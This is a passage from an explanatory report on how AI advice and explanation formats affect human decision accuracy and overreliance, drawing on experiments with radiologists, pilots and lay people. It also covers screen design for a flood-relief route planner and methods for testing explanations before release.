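| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The changes are measured against people's accuracy without AI. Rationales raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. The drop was significantly larger than with the simplest format, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. On these figures, rationales lead to more correct answers than the simplest format when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

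Counting correct answers gives all errors equal weight. At the accuracy in the experiment, rationales would prevent about four errors per 100 photographs by getting people to accept correct advice, and add about one by getting them to accept wrong advice. If the added error did more than about four times as much harm as each error prevented, as a missed melanoma might well do, a bare recommendation would be the better choice.

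Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians for open-ended diagnoses of skin diseases. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by about 26 percentage points when it gave a prediction alone and about 18 when it added a rationale. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news office reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the difference between the two formats could easily be due to chance (*p* = .268).

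Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format, which the researchers interpret as resilience. Part of the reason may be that physicians who were rarely right without AI had few right answers to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence of resilience, since the students deferred to the AI more often on the same task. Rationales also brought physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy, which could help them decide when to seek a second opinion even if their accuracy doesn't improve.

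### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for rationales among specialists. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis.

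| Format | AI's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

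(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself accurate.)

The radiologists with step-by-step rationales did 7.2 points better than those with a plain diagnosis and 9.7 points better than those with the list. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. Its advice was right five points more often than with the plain diagnosis, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. It was right 15 points more often than with the list, which is more than enough to explain the 9.7-point gap.

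Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. The odds of a correct answer with step-by-step rationales were still about 1.7 times those with the plain diagnosis and 2.8 times those with the list. Such a model can only partly correct for the formats being wrong about different patients.

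Second, the researchers kept only the patients on whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was then 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the step-by-step rationale, compared with 77.6% for the control group. The advantage of the step-by-step rationale was no longer significant. They point out that this method discards the cases where the format mattered most, but the formats gave different advice in those cases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

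The researchers conclude that the rationales helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step rationales, and about the same share of those that came with little or no explanation. There is still a good practical case for step-by-step rationales, because a hospital would benefit from the more accurate diagnoses as well as from any effect of the explanation. The hospital would need to repeat the comparison with a current model, since newer models may gain less from being told to reason step by step.

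### Why the experiments disagree

Whether the reader can check a rationale's steps explains more of these results than anything else. Rationales did well on LSAT questions, where the text contains everything needed to test an argument, but poorly when people had to predict a student's result or judge the promise of an innovation. Lane and colleagues' comparison is the most useful because the same people judged the same proposals, and a rationale increased agreement only on matters of opinion. In that study, evaluators who looked more closely at factual grounds for rejection overruled the AI more often, particularly if they had a rationale. None of the experiments varied how easily people could check a rationale while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation remains an inference.

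Expertise seems to matter mainly because it helps people check the AI's recommendation. In the MIT article, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's with it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. Training in a field is not always enough. In a study of 257 medical students, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations improved diagnoses when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. In the competition, rationales affected experts and other evaluators alike, though "expert" meant someone affiliated with the organiser. The people who did well with rationales on the LSAT were not specialists.

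Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but it is largely untested. In a working-paper version of the competition study, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) connect the results with the high mental load of rapid screening. People in a hurry may judge a rationale by how well it reads. But none of these experiments compared the same rationale with and without a deadline.

The accuracy of the advice helps explain why a format can lead people to correct fewer of the AI's errors and still improve their decisions overall. In the skin experiment, lay people given rationales accepted more errors but also gave more correct answers, because the AI was usually right. Accuracy cannot explain the difference between Cohen and colleagues' two experiments, since the AI was right 60% of the time in both.

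Formats with the same name can also differ in content. The LSAT rationales discussed every possible answer, and in a sense the radiologists' list did too, yet radiologists often followed the list when its first diagnosis was wrong. One of the LSAT options was always right, whereas the radiologists' list omitted the right diagnosis for 20% of patients. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage people from thinking of other diagnoses.

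### Which format suits which task

The evidence supports some starting points, though an organisation should test them on its own operators.

| Task | Format to try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an argument against a text | Short rationale covering every option | One LSAT experiment with 20 people per format. That covering every option helped is inference. |
| Judging shapes, maps or images without specialist training | Probability for each option, with evidence marked on the image | The puzzle experiment is suggestive for probabilities. Marking the evidence is inference from the maze experiments. |
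| Specialist diagnosis | Step-by-step rationale or plain prediction, whichever gives better results locally | The radiologists did best with step-by-step rationales, but the physicians did not. |
| Screening proposals on matters of opinion | Bare recommendation, with reasons only for factual failings | Lane and colleagues found no gain from rationales. Keeping the factual reasons is inference. |
| Advice to lay people where a missed error is very costly | Prediction and confidence, without persuasive prose | Lay people accepted more errors with rationales. The weighting of costs is inference. |
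| Decisions within seconds | Recommendation and the one fact that decided it | Inference, partly from the convoy experiments |

Before showing probabilities, the organisation should group past recommendations by their stated probability and calculate what share of each group was right. If recommendations marked 90% were right no more often than those marked 60%, the number can't help an operator choose which to check, and the organisation should leave it off the screen.

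For the relief planner, a short rationale built on the flood report is a reasonable choice, because one telephone call can check it.

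## Arranging the screen and the order of steps

A planner could check the rationale for route B with one telephone call, but may not do so if the Accept button is at the top of the screen and the flood report is three clicks away. Designers decide what the operator sees at once, whether reasons against a recommendation appear beside the reasons for it, and how much work it takes to overrule the recommendation. They also decide the order of steps, including whether the operator thinks about the problem before seeing the system's answer.

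### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement so that the person thinks it through. Doctors already used checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules that made them exclude an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

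- **On demand:** the advice appeared only if they clicked a button.
- **Decide first:** they answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

| Finding the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
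| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have made them doubt good advice too.

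Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got the whole task right more often with forcing (11% against 2%). The gain for others was smaller (6% against 3%) and could be due to chance.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before listening, while the other half judged first and could revise after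 seeing it.

Judging first made no difference overall. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This gap is weak evidence that making physicians judge first lowers their accuracy, because a simple test on the reported averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. The last block was also unusual because the researchers had paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

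More worryingly, once the AI deteriorated, the physicians who judged first gave final answers that were less accurate than their initial ones, which had stayed about equally accurate in every block. The initial answers they abandoned were often right. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

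When Xu's clinicians compare an AI's diagnosis with one they already have in mind, a disagreement doesn't show them who is right either. The heart-sound AI answered only "normal" or "abnormal", so it gave the physicians no reasoning to check. When a planner has chosen A and the system recommends B, the screen needs to show the flood report, which explains the disagreement.

### Giving evidence without a recommendation

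Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that cognitive forcing only makes the system pause before giving its opinion. Miller compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision software resembles Bluster, and Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which resembles Prudence:

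1. The system may narrow the options to a plausible few, without picking one.
2. The operator chooses an option to examine.
3. The system shows evidence for and against it.
4. The operator examines other options in the same way, then decides.

In Miller's prototype for skin lesions, the software narrows seven diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour). A contrastive explanation would give the evidence against the doctor's alternative but not the evidence for it, because such an explanation is meant to defend the system's choice.

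Miller supports the proposal with a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who quickly adopted a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it did best.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. They measured evidence with a "weight of evidence", which for a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x* is

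log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If the river is high on 60% of the days when route A is flooded and on 15% of other days, a high river has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, for "flooded" and about −1.4 for "not flooded".

Each participant judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about six.

| Shown to participants | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
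|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices, no answer | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices also matched their confidence to their accuracy slightly better than those given an answer, and took no longer. But evidence can mislead, just as a recommendation can. For one expensive house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw this evidence in a follow-up study chose "medium".

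The results also depend on the model being wrong half the time. People rejected 20.6 percentage points more of the wrong answers when shown all the evidence than when shown a recommendation, but also 6.6 points more of the right ones. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one, showing the recommendation would produce more correct decisions once the model was right more than about 76% of the time (20.6/27.2). If only half the extra rejections led to the right answer, the threshold would be about 61%. An organisation whose system clearly outperforms its operators could lose accuracy by hiding the recommendation.

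Showing evidence without a recommendation could slow operators down. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Decisions took an average of 48.5 seconds with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

Benk and Miller nevertheless favour the slower design, because people given recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence. Two people can be equally accurate and differ in this way. Suppose half the sets contain the theme. One person spots 60% of the real themes and wrongly accepts 20% of the false ones, while another spots 80% and wrongly accepts 40%. Both are right 70% of the time. Signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to say yes, measures that readiness as

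*c* = −½ [ *Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false-alarm rate) ],

where *Z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Here *c* is about 0.29 for the cautious person and −0.29 for the other.

The shift, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", isn't necessarily harmful. People without AI were very cautious in this task, so a lower threshold could also mean missing fewer real themes. The shift would be dangerous in a criminal investigation, where a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person, but it might be welcome in screening for a treatable disease.

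Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions of medium or high stakes, made by accountable people with time to explore, but concedes that operators who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

### Helping before there is a decision to make

Both approaches begin when someone needs an answer, but pilots prepare earlier by keeping track of airports where they could land if something went wrong. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested software that supports this habit. They put 32 professional pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator and gave them three reasons to divert: an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of Hamburg airport.

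All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with weather, runways and fuel. Some had only this plain table. In the "continuous support" version, the table was available throughout the flight and showed possible problems in yellow or red. Another version recommended up to three airports once the emergency began, and the last combined continuous support with these recommendations.

The Hamburg case tested whether pilots would think of something the software didn't consider. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for all the other flights diverting there.

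| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The pilots without AI did best, but only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. The result is therefore stronger evidence for caution about recommendations than for continuous support. The researchers had told everyone that the AI considered nothing outside the table, but this general warning did not protect the pilots. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of traffic had set the recommendations aside and reasoned for themselves.

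The colours also influenced pilots. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway or didn't mention it, but many who saw it marked in red found the colour hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe.

The evidence for continuous support is stronger on speed. After the engine failure, pilots who had it decided 99 seconds sooner than those with the plain table. During the heart attack, those with both forms of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though this difference was borderline. They had already chosen Casablanca for an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. When Hamburg closed, the decision was not urgent and the groups did not differ in speed.

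*Beyond Recommendations* therefore leaves room for recommendations, and *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which draws on it, argues that they should either be easy to verify or come after step-by-step help. The pilots' questions suggest what such help should include. Only three wondered why the system had recommended an airport, but 17 wanted to know exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach.

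### Adapting to the operator's trust

The right amount of friction may depend on how much the operator trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed simulated patients. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned which answers were right, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

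The researchers then changed what people saw according to their last trust rating. The AI added reasons for its answer when the rating was below 5, which reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. When the rating was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong, and overreliance fell by 10% to 23%. Accuracy improved in both cases. The reliance figures cover only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. For the science questions, a ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

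Showing the explanations every time helped less, and always showing supporting reasons made doctors less accurate. People may stop reading an argument that always appears. The supporting reasons also came with a 15-second wait before anyone could answer, which may account for some of the benefit.

Few workplaces could copy this method. Participants learned the right answer after every decision, whereas a relief planner may never find out whether A was open. The software also had to ask people how much they trusted it, because none of five ways of estimating trust from their behaviour worked well. Low trust may also be justified, and an operator who has just noticed an error by the system should still be able to see the reasons against its next recommendation. It seems safer to let trust affect which reasons come first, while keeping the reasons for and against available.

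### What to show first, and what the buttons should do

Progressive disclosure means showing a little at first and the rest when the operator asks. It keeps the screen readable, but many operators will never open the rest. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a source. Anything that could change the decision should therefore be visible from the start, including specific things the system missed. Full records and calculations can stay hidden until the operator clicks to see them.

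The deciding fact and what the system missed should appear above the accept button, so that an operator reading from top to bottom sees them before accepting. A short reason against the recommendation should appear beside the reason for it, since the best of Rudolph's trainees looked for one. Both that reason and the notice of omissions should be specific to the case.

Overruling a recommendation should take about as much effort as accepting it. If one click sends the truck by B, while choosing A requires a new plan and a written justification, a tired planner has a reason to choose B regardless of the roads. The system can work out the main alternatives in advance and give each its own button. No experiment described here isolated the effect of the buttons, so this advice rests on the general finding that people avoid checks that take too much effort.

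Some tasks need a different arrangement. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups to oversee an AI that had graded student tests and then to design a better screen. Participants removed the "accept" button, because it tempted them to regrade every test, and put borderline cases in a separate area. Nobody tested whether these changes caught more errors. The changes make sense for a large batch of routine results, but would be dangerous for a relief truck, because a recommendation that takes effect unless someone objects can go ahead without anyone having checked it.

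Time pressure limits all of these choices. During the simulated heart attack, 16 of the 24 pilots with some form of AI support considered only the first airport in the table, so under pressure the order of a list can work like a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues' waiting period would use up all the time of a dispatcher who had 30 seconds, and Benk and Miller's participants needed more than 30 seconds when they were given evidence alone. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical events, participants ranked a summary of the information as more effective than no AI, with or without a recommendation. Their rankings don't establish which led to better decisions. For urgent work, slow thinking is probably best done before the emergency, as with the pilots.

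### A screen for the relief planner

It is 12:10, six hours after the flood report, and the load must arrive by 14:10. The screen could show the following, from top to bottom.

| Element | What the planner sees | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Road map, open all morning | Status of A, B and C, with the time of each report | The planner can prepare before the load is ready, as the pilots did. |
| Question before the recommendation | "Have you heard anything about these roads that is not on the map?" | It brings the phone call to mind before the planner sees B, and takes seconds. |
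| Recommendation | "Take B: 95 minutes, 25 to spare." | The system is usually right, so hiding its answer could cost accuracy. |
| Routes side by side | One point for and one against each. For A: "60 minutes" and "open flood report". | The planner can test B instead of only reading its defence. |
| Latest departure | A 13:10, B 12:35, C 12:20 | It shows that there is time for a two-minute call. |
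| Deciding fact | "A ruled out by a report from 06:10", with the road office's number | One call can settle it. |
| Not considered | Whether A has reopened, bridge weight limits on B, roadworks on B since Friday | The planner reads the gaps before reaching the buttons. |
| Three equal buttons | "Send by A", "Send by B", "Send by C", none selected in advance | Overruling takes no more work than accepting. |
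| Details on request | Past floods, travel-time inputs, attribution scores | They help with a closer check but would crowd the main screen. |

Red should mark only problems that would rule out a route, so that a minor problem doesn't discourage the planner from choosing a good route.

If the planner types "driver says A is open" in reply to the question, the system should recalculate and show both results: "If A is open, take A: 60 minutes, 60 to spare. If not, take B. Ask the road office about the south bridge." The planner's information then appears beside the system's, and both stay unconfirmed until someone calls. The button for A should ask the planner to confirm that the road is open, and the button for B that the bridges can carry the truck. Otherwise, only planners who disagree with the system would have to provide proof.

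If the truck had to leave within a minute, the planner would have no time for the question or the details. The screen should then show only the recommended route, the fact that decided it and any unchecked danger on that route, with the three buttons below.

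## Testing an explanation before release

Nobody has yet used the relief planner's screen, and its design draws on experiments in which students, online volunteers, pilots and doctors did other tasks with other software. An organisation therefore has to test whether an explanation helps its own operators. Because a trial takes people away from their jobs, it makes sense to check first, from past records, whether the information on the screen could improve decisions at all.

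### What the information could be worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, value a piece of information by how much it would improve the choices of an ideal decision-maker. This imaginary person knows how often each outcome follows each piece of information and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. Let *D* be the decisions that operators already make with the system's help, *V* the new information, and *R* the ideal decision-maker's average payoff. The value of the new information is

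*R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*).

Past decisions serve as a proxy for all the information that the operators and the system already use, because their decisions should vary with that information.

Suppose route A had an open flood report on 100 past days. The system recommended B every time and the planners always accepted. A had in fact reopened on 40 of those days. Compared with B, taking A saves 35 minutes if it is open and loses 60 if it is closed, because the truck has to turn back. Taking A every day would lose an average of 22 minutes (0.4 × 35 − 0.6 × 60), so without further information the ideal planner also takes B. The screen could add any of the following:

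| Added to the screen | What the ideal planner does | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| "B is the safer route" | Takes B, since the message is the same every day | 0 minutes |
| Age of the flood report | Takes A if the report is at least six hours old (A was open on 35 of 50 such days) and B otherwise (open on 5 of 50) | 3.25 minutes |
| The road office's telephone number | Makes a two-minute call and takes A if it is open | 12 minutes |

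If planners already called the office before deciding, their decisions would reflect whether A was open, and telling them the report's age would add nothing.

With real records, an analyst can train one statistical model to predict the outcome from past decisions alone and another from those decisions plus the new information. The analyst then finds the best action under each model and compares the average payoffs on cases that were not used to train either model.

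Guo and colleagues tested the approach on 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with a model's prediction. People saw six features of each house, but the researchers labelled two of them only "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six features and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The two models were about equally accurate, but the first could add more than twice as much to people's own guesses, according to the formula. In the experiment, the first model cut people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0, so the formula ranked the models correctly but predicted the size of the difference poorly.

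The choice of explanation mattered more. With the first model, errors fell by 5.9 points when the display showed ordinary attribution scores, about the same as the 6.0 points with no explanation. They fell by 6.9 points when the display also highlighted the features that added most to the information already in people's own guesses. With the second model, the same highlighting cut errors by only 5.3 points, less than that model's average across all displays. The researchers designed the task to include the gap in people's knowledge, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept.

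The method can also suggest what an explanation should point out. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, applied it to people judging whether videos were deepfakes. Of the seven features they examined, a flickering face was the one people used least and the AI used most. Seeing the AI's prediction did not close this gap. An explanation that pointed out the flicker would therefore be worth testing.

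These values are upper limits because they assume an ideal planner who knows what a six-hour-old report implies. RoboLeader's participants did not know this. A value near zero is a good reason to drop an item from the screen, but a high value only justifies testing it.

The same reasoning can show when no explanation could improve people's performance much. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues re-analysed two older experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and showing them changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the other, people did badly at spotting fake hotel reviews without help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points.

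Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so most of the benefit may not have come from which words were highlighted. In a separate re-analysis of the hotel experiment, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the AI consistently outperformed the people. This is a likely explanation, because anything that made people accept the AI's advice more often would have raised their accuracy. They conclude that the task was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together.

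### Setting up the trial

A trial needs at least four arms, and the hotel experiment suggests a fifth.

| Arm | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | How well operators decide without the system |
| System alone | The result of accepting everything. This needs no operators, only the system's answers to the same cases. |
| Bare recommendation | The effect of the advice itself |
| Recommendation with explanation | The effect of the explanation, by comparison with the bare recommendation |
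| Recommendation with a sham explanation (optional) | Whether the content matters. The sham has the same layout and length, but its reasons come from another case. |

Evaluators should assign operators to trial arms at random, because operators who volunteer for the new display may differ from their colleagues in ways that also affect their decisions.

The participants should be people who do the job. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used lay people or online workers and seven simulated the AI. Tests with online workers can show whether a display is readable, but not whether an experienced dispatcher would notice that a recommended ambulance is on the wrong side of a closed bridge.

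Operators should also have their usual workload during the test, including phone calls and interruptions. A planner with nothing to do but study one recommendation will check it more carefully than a planner with six trucks waiting.

The organisation must tell participants how it will score their decisions. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that reported flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only ten gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. If nobody tells planners how much worse a missed deadline is than a wasted half-hour, two planners can sensibly choose different routes, and a researcher has no grounds for calling either choice a mistake. Participants also need to know roughly how accurate the system is, from a stated figure or from practice cases with feedback.

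Cases should come from past work with known outcomes, and operators working alone should get some of them wrong. If the cases are too easy, operators don't need the advice and every display will look equally good. If they are so hard that the system always does better, the best strategy is to accept everything. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested their task in advance to avoid both problems. The task was to predict whether students would graduate, and people working alone were right about 70% of the time. The researchers then limited a simulated AI to 73% accuracy, although real models easily exceed 95% on the same data. This kept the AI's accuracy close to that of people working alone, but an organisation deciding whether to release its own system should test that system at its real accuracy.

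A set of 40 cases for relief planners might look like this:

| Recommendation | What the planner can find out | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Nothing unusual | 28 |
| Right | A caller reports that a road is open but means a different road | 4 |
| Wrong | The evidence on the screen contains the error | 4 |
| Wrong | The system lacks a decisive fact, which reaches the planner by telephone | 4 |

The last group tests whether the explanation helps planners connect outside information with the recommendation. The mistaken callers are just as important, because without them a planner who overruled the system after every phone call would get a perfect score on this group and learn a dangerous habit.

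### Measuring the kind of error

Final accuracy doesn't show how an explanation changed people's decisions. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice, then calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
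- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose two groups of planners each make 200 decisions between two routes. One group sees explanation P and the other explanation Q. In each group the system is right 160 times, and the planners' first answers are right 120 times. Planners who already agree with the system keep their answer.

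| | Explanation P | Explanation Q |
|---|---|---|
| First answer and system both right | 100 of 100 finally right | 100 of 100 finally right |
| First answer wrong, system right (relative AI reliance) | 57 of 60 (95%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| First answer right, system wrong (relative self-reliance) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| First answer and system both wrong | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| **Correct final decisions** | **163 of 200 (81.5%)** | **163 of 200 (81.5%)** |
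| Wrong recommendations accepted | 34 | 22 |
| Right recommendations overruled | 3 | 15 |
| Error recovery | 6 of 40 (15%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

Planners are equally accurate with either explanation, and slightly more accurate than the system alone (80%). But P mostly persuades planners to accept the system's advice. Q helps them keep a right answer, but it also leads them to reject more good advice. If accepting a wrong route does more harm than rejecting a right one, Q is the better choice. If the system were right 95% of the time and planners responded the same way, P would produce about 11 more correct decisions per 200 than Q.

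In Schemmer and colleagues' own trial, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half its advice was wrong. They did not tell participants how accurate it was.

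That choice affects the apparent benefit. If about 55% of people's first answers are right, whether or not the system is right, the two changes together would add about 1.4 percentage points to final accuracy at the trial's error rate and about 3.4 at the model's real error rate. The second figure also assumes that people would respond in the same way to a more reliable system.

Both rates leave out cases where the person and the system start with the same wrong answer. These cases matter a great deal to a relief planner. For example, a planner may, like the system, choose B first, then read in the explanation that the system has had no news of A since 06:10, call the road office and switch to A. Error recovery counts this correction, so a trial should report it along with the two rates.

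Asking operators for a first answer can also change their final one. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had to answer first accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the advice immediately. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found the opposite in a task about meals. If operators won't have to give a first answer in the released system, they shouldn't have to in the main trial. The organisation could collect first answers in a smaller side trial, or have the same operators decide the cases without advice some weeks earlier.

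For quantities, such as how much stock to order, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the advice on a continuous scale. If a demand planner intends to order 100 units, is advised to order 140 and then orders 130, they have moved three-quarters of the way. This doesn't show whether changing the order was a good idea, so the trial also has to compare the order with actual demand.

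The trial should record how long operators take to make each decision, separately for right and wrong recommendations. Extra time on the wrong ones may be useful if operators spend it checking, but a busy control room may not have time for every decision to take longer.

Operators can also state how sure they are of each decision. If they are right in only 70% of the decisions they call 90% certain, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. An explanation that raises their confidence without raising their accuracy makes them more overconfident.

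The results can also show what to fix. Guo and colleagues split the shortfall from ideal decisions into a part caused by following the system too often or too rarely overall and a part caused by following it in the wrong cases. Bansal and colleagues had suspected overreliance in their law-school experiment, but in the re-analysis almost all the shortfall came from following the AI in the wrong cases. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, because they needed help recognising which answers were doubtful.

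### What ratings are good for

Asking operators whether an explanation is clear, satisfying or trustworthy is much easier than counting their errors, but their answers can lead to the wrong design.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether plates of food exceeded a given fat content. Sixty-five of them saw an AI's answers, explained for half the plates by a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and for the other half by four pictures of similar plates. Most people trusted the ingredient lists more (65%) and preferred them (63%). But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the pictures. When it was right, they did about equally well with either. An organisation that had relied on a survey of trust and preference would have released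 the ingredient lists, the worse of the two explanations.

Testers often ask people to guess what the AI will answer instead of having them make a real decision. That would not have helped either. In a separate experiment with 183 people, guesses were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, and this time most people preferred the pictures. Guessing tests are still useful for checking whether a stated reason matches the system's behaviour.

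Trust ratings are a weak predictor of what people do. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between reported trust and how often people agreed with the AI was 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement.

Ratings help designers find out why a display failed. If operators rate a panel as unclear, the designer can ask which label confused them. Ratings also matter because operators who find a display irritating may stop reading it after the trial, even if it worked well when they had to use it. Asking a few people to think aloud can also reveal misunderstandings early. Those people shouldn't count towards the main results, since Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking through a decision makes people think harder about it.

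### How many operators a trial needs

What limits the trial is the number of wrong recommendations that operators see, not the total number of decisions. Suppose operators with a bare recommendation accept 40% of the wrong ones, and the organisation hopes that the explanation will reduce this to 30%. A standard formula gives the number of wrong recommendations needed in each arm:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

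Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates, and 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The answer is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 353.

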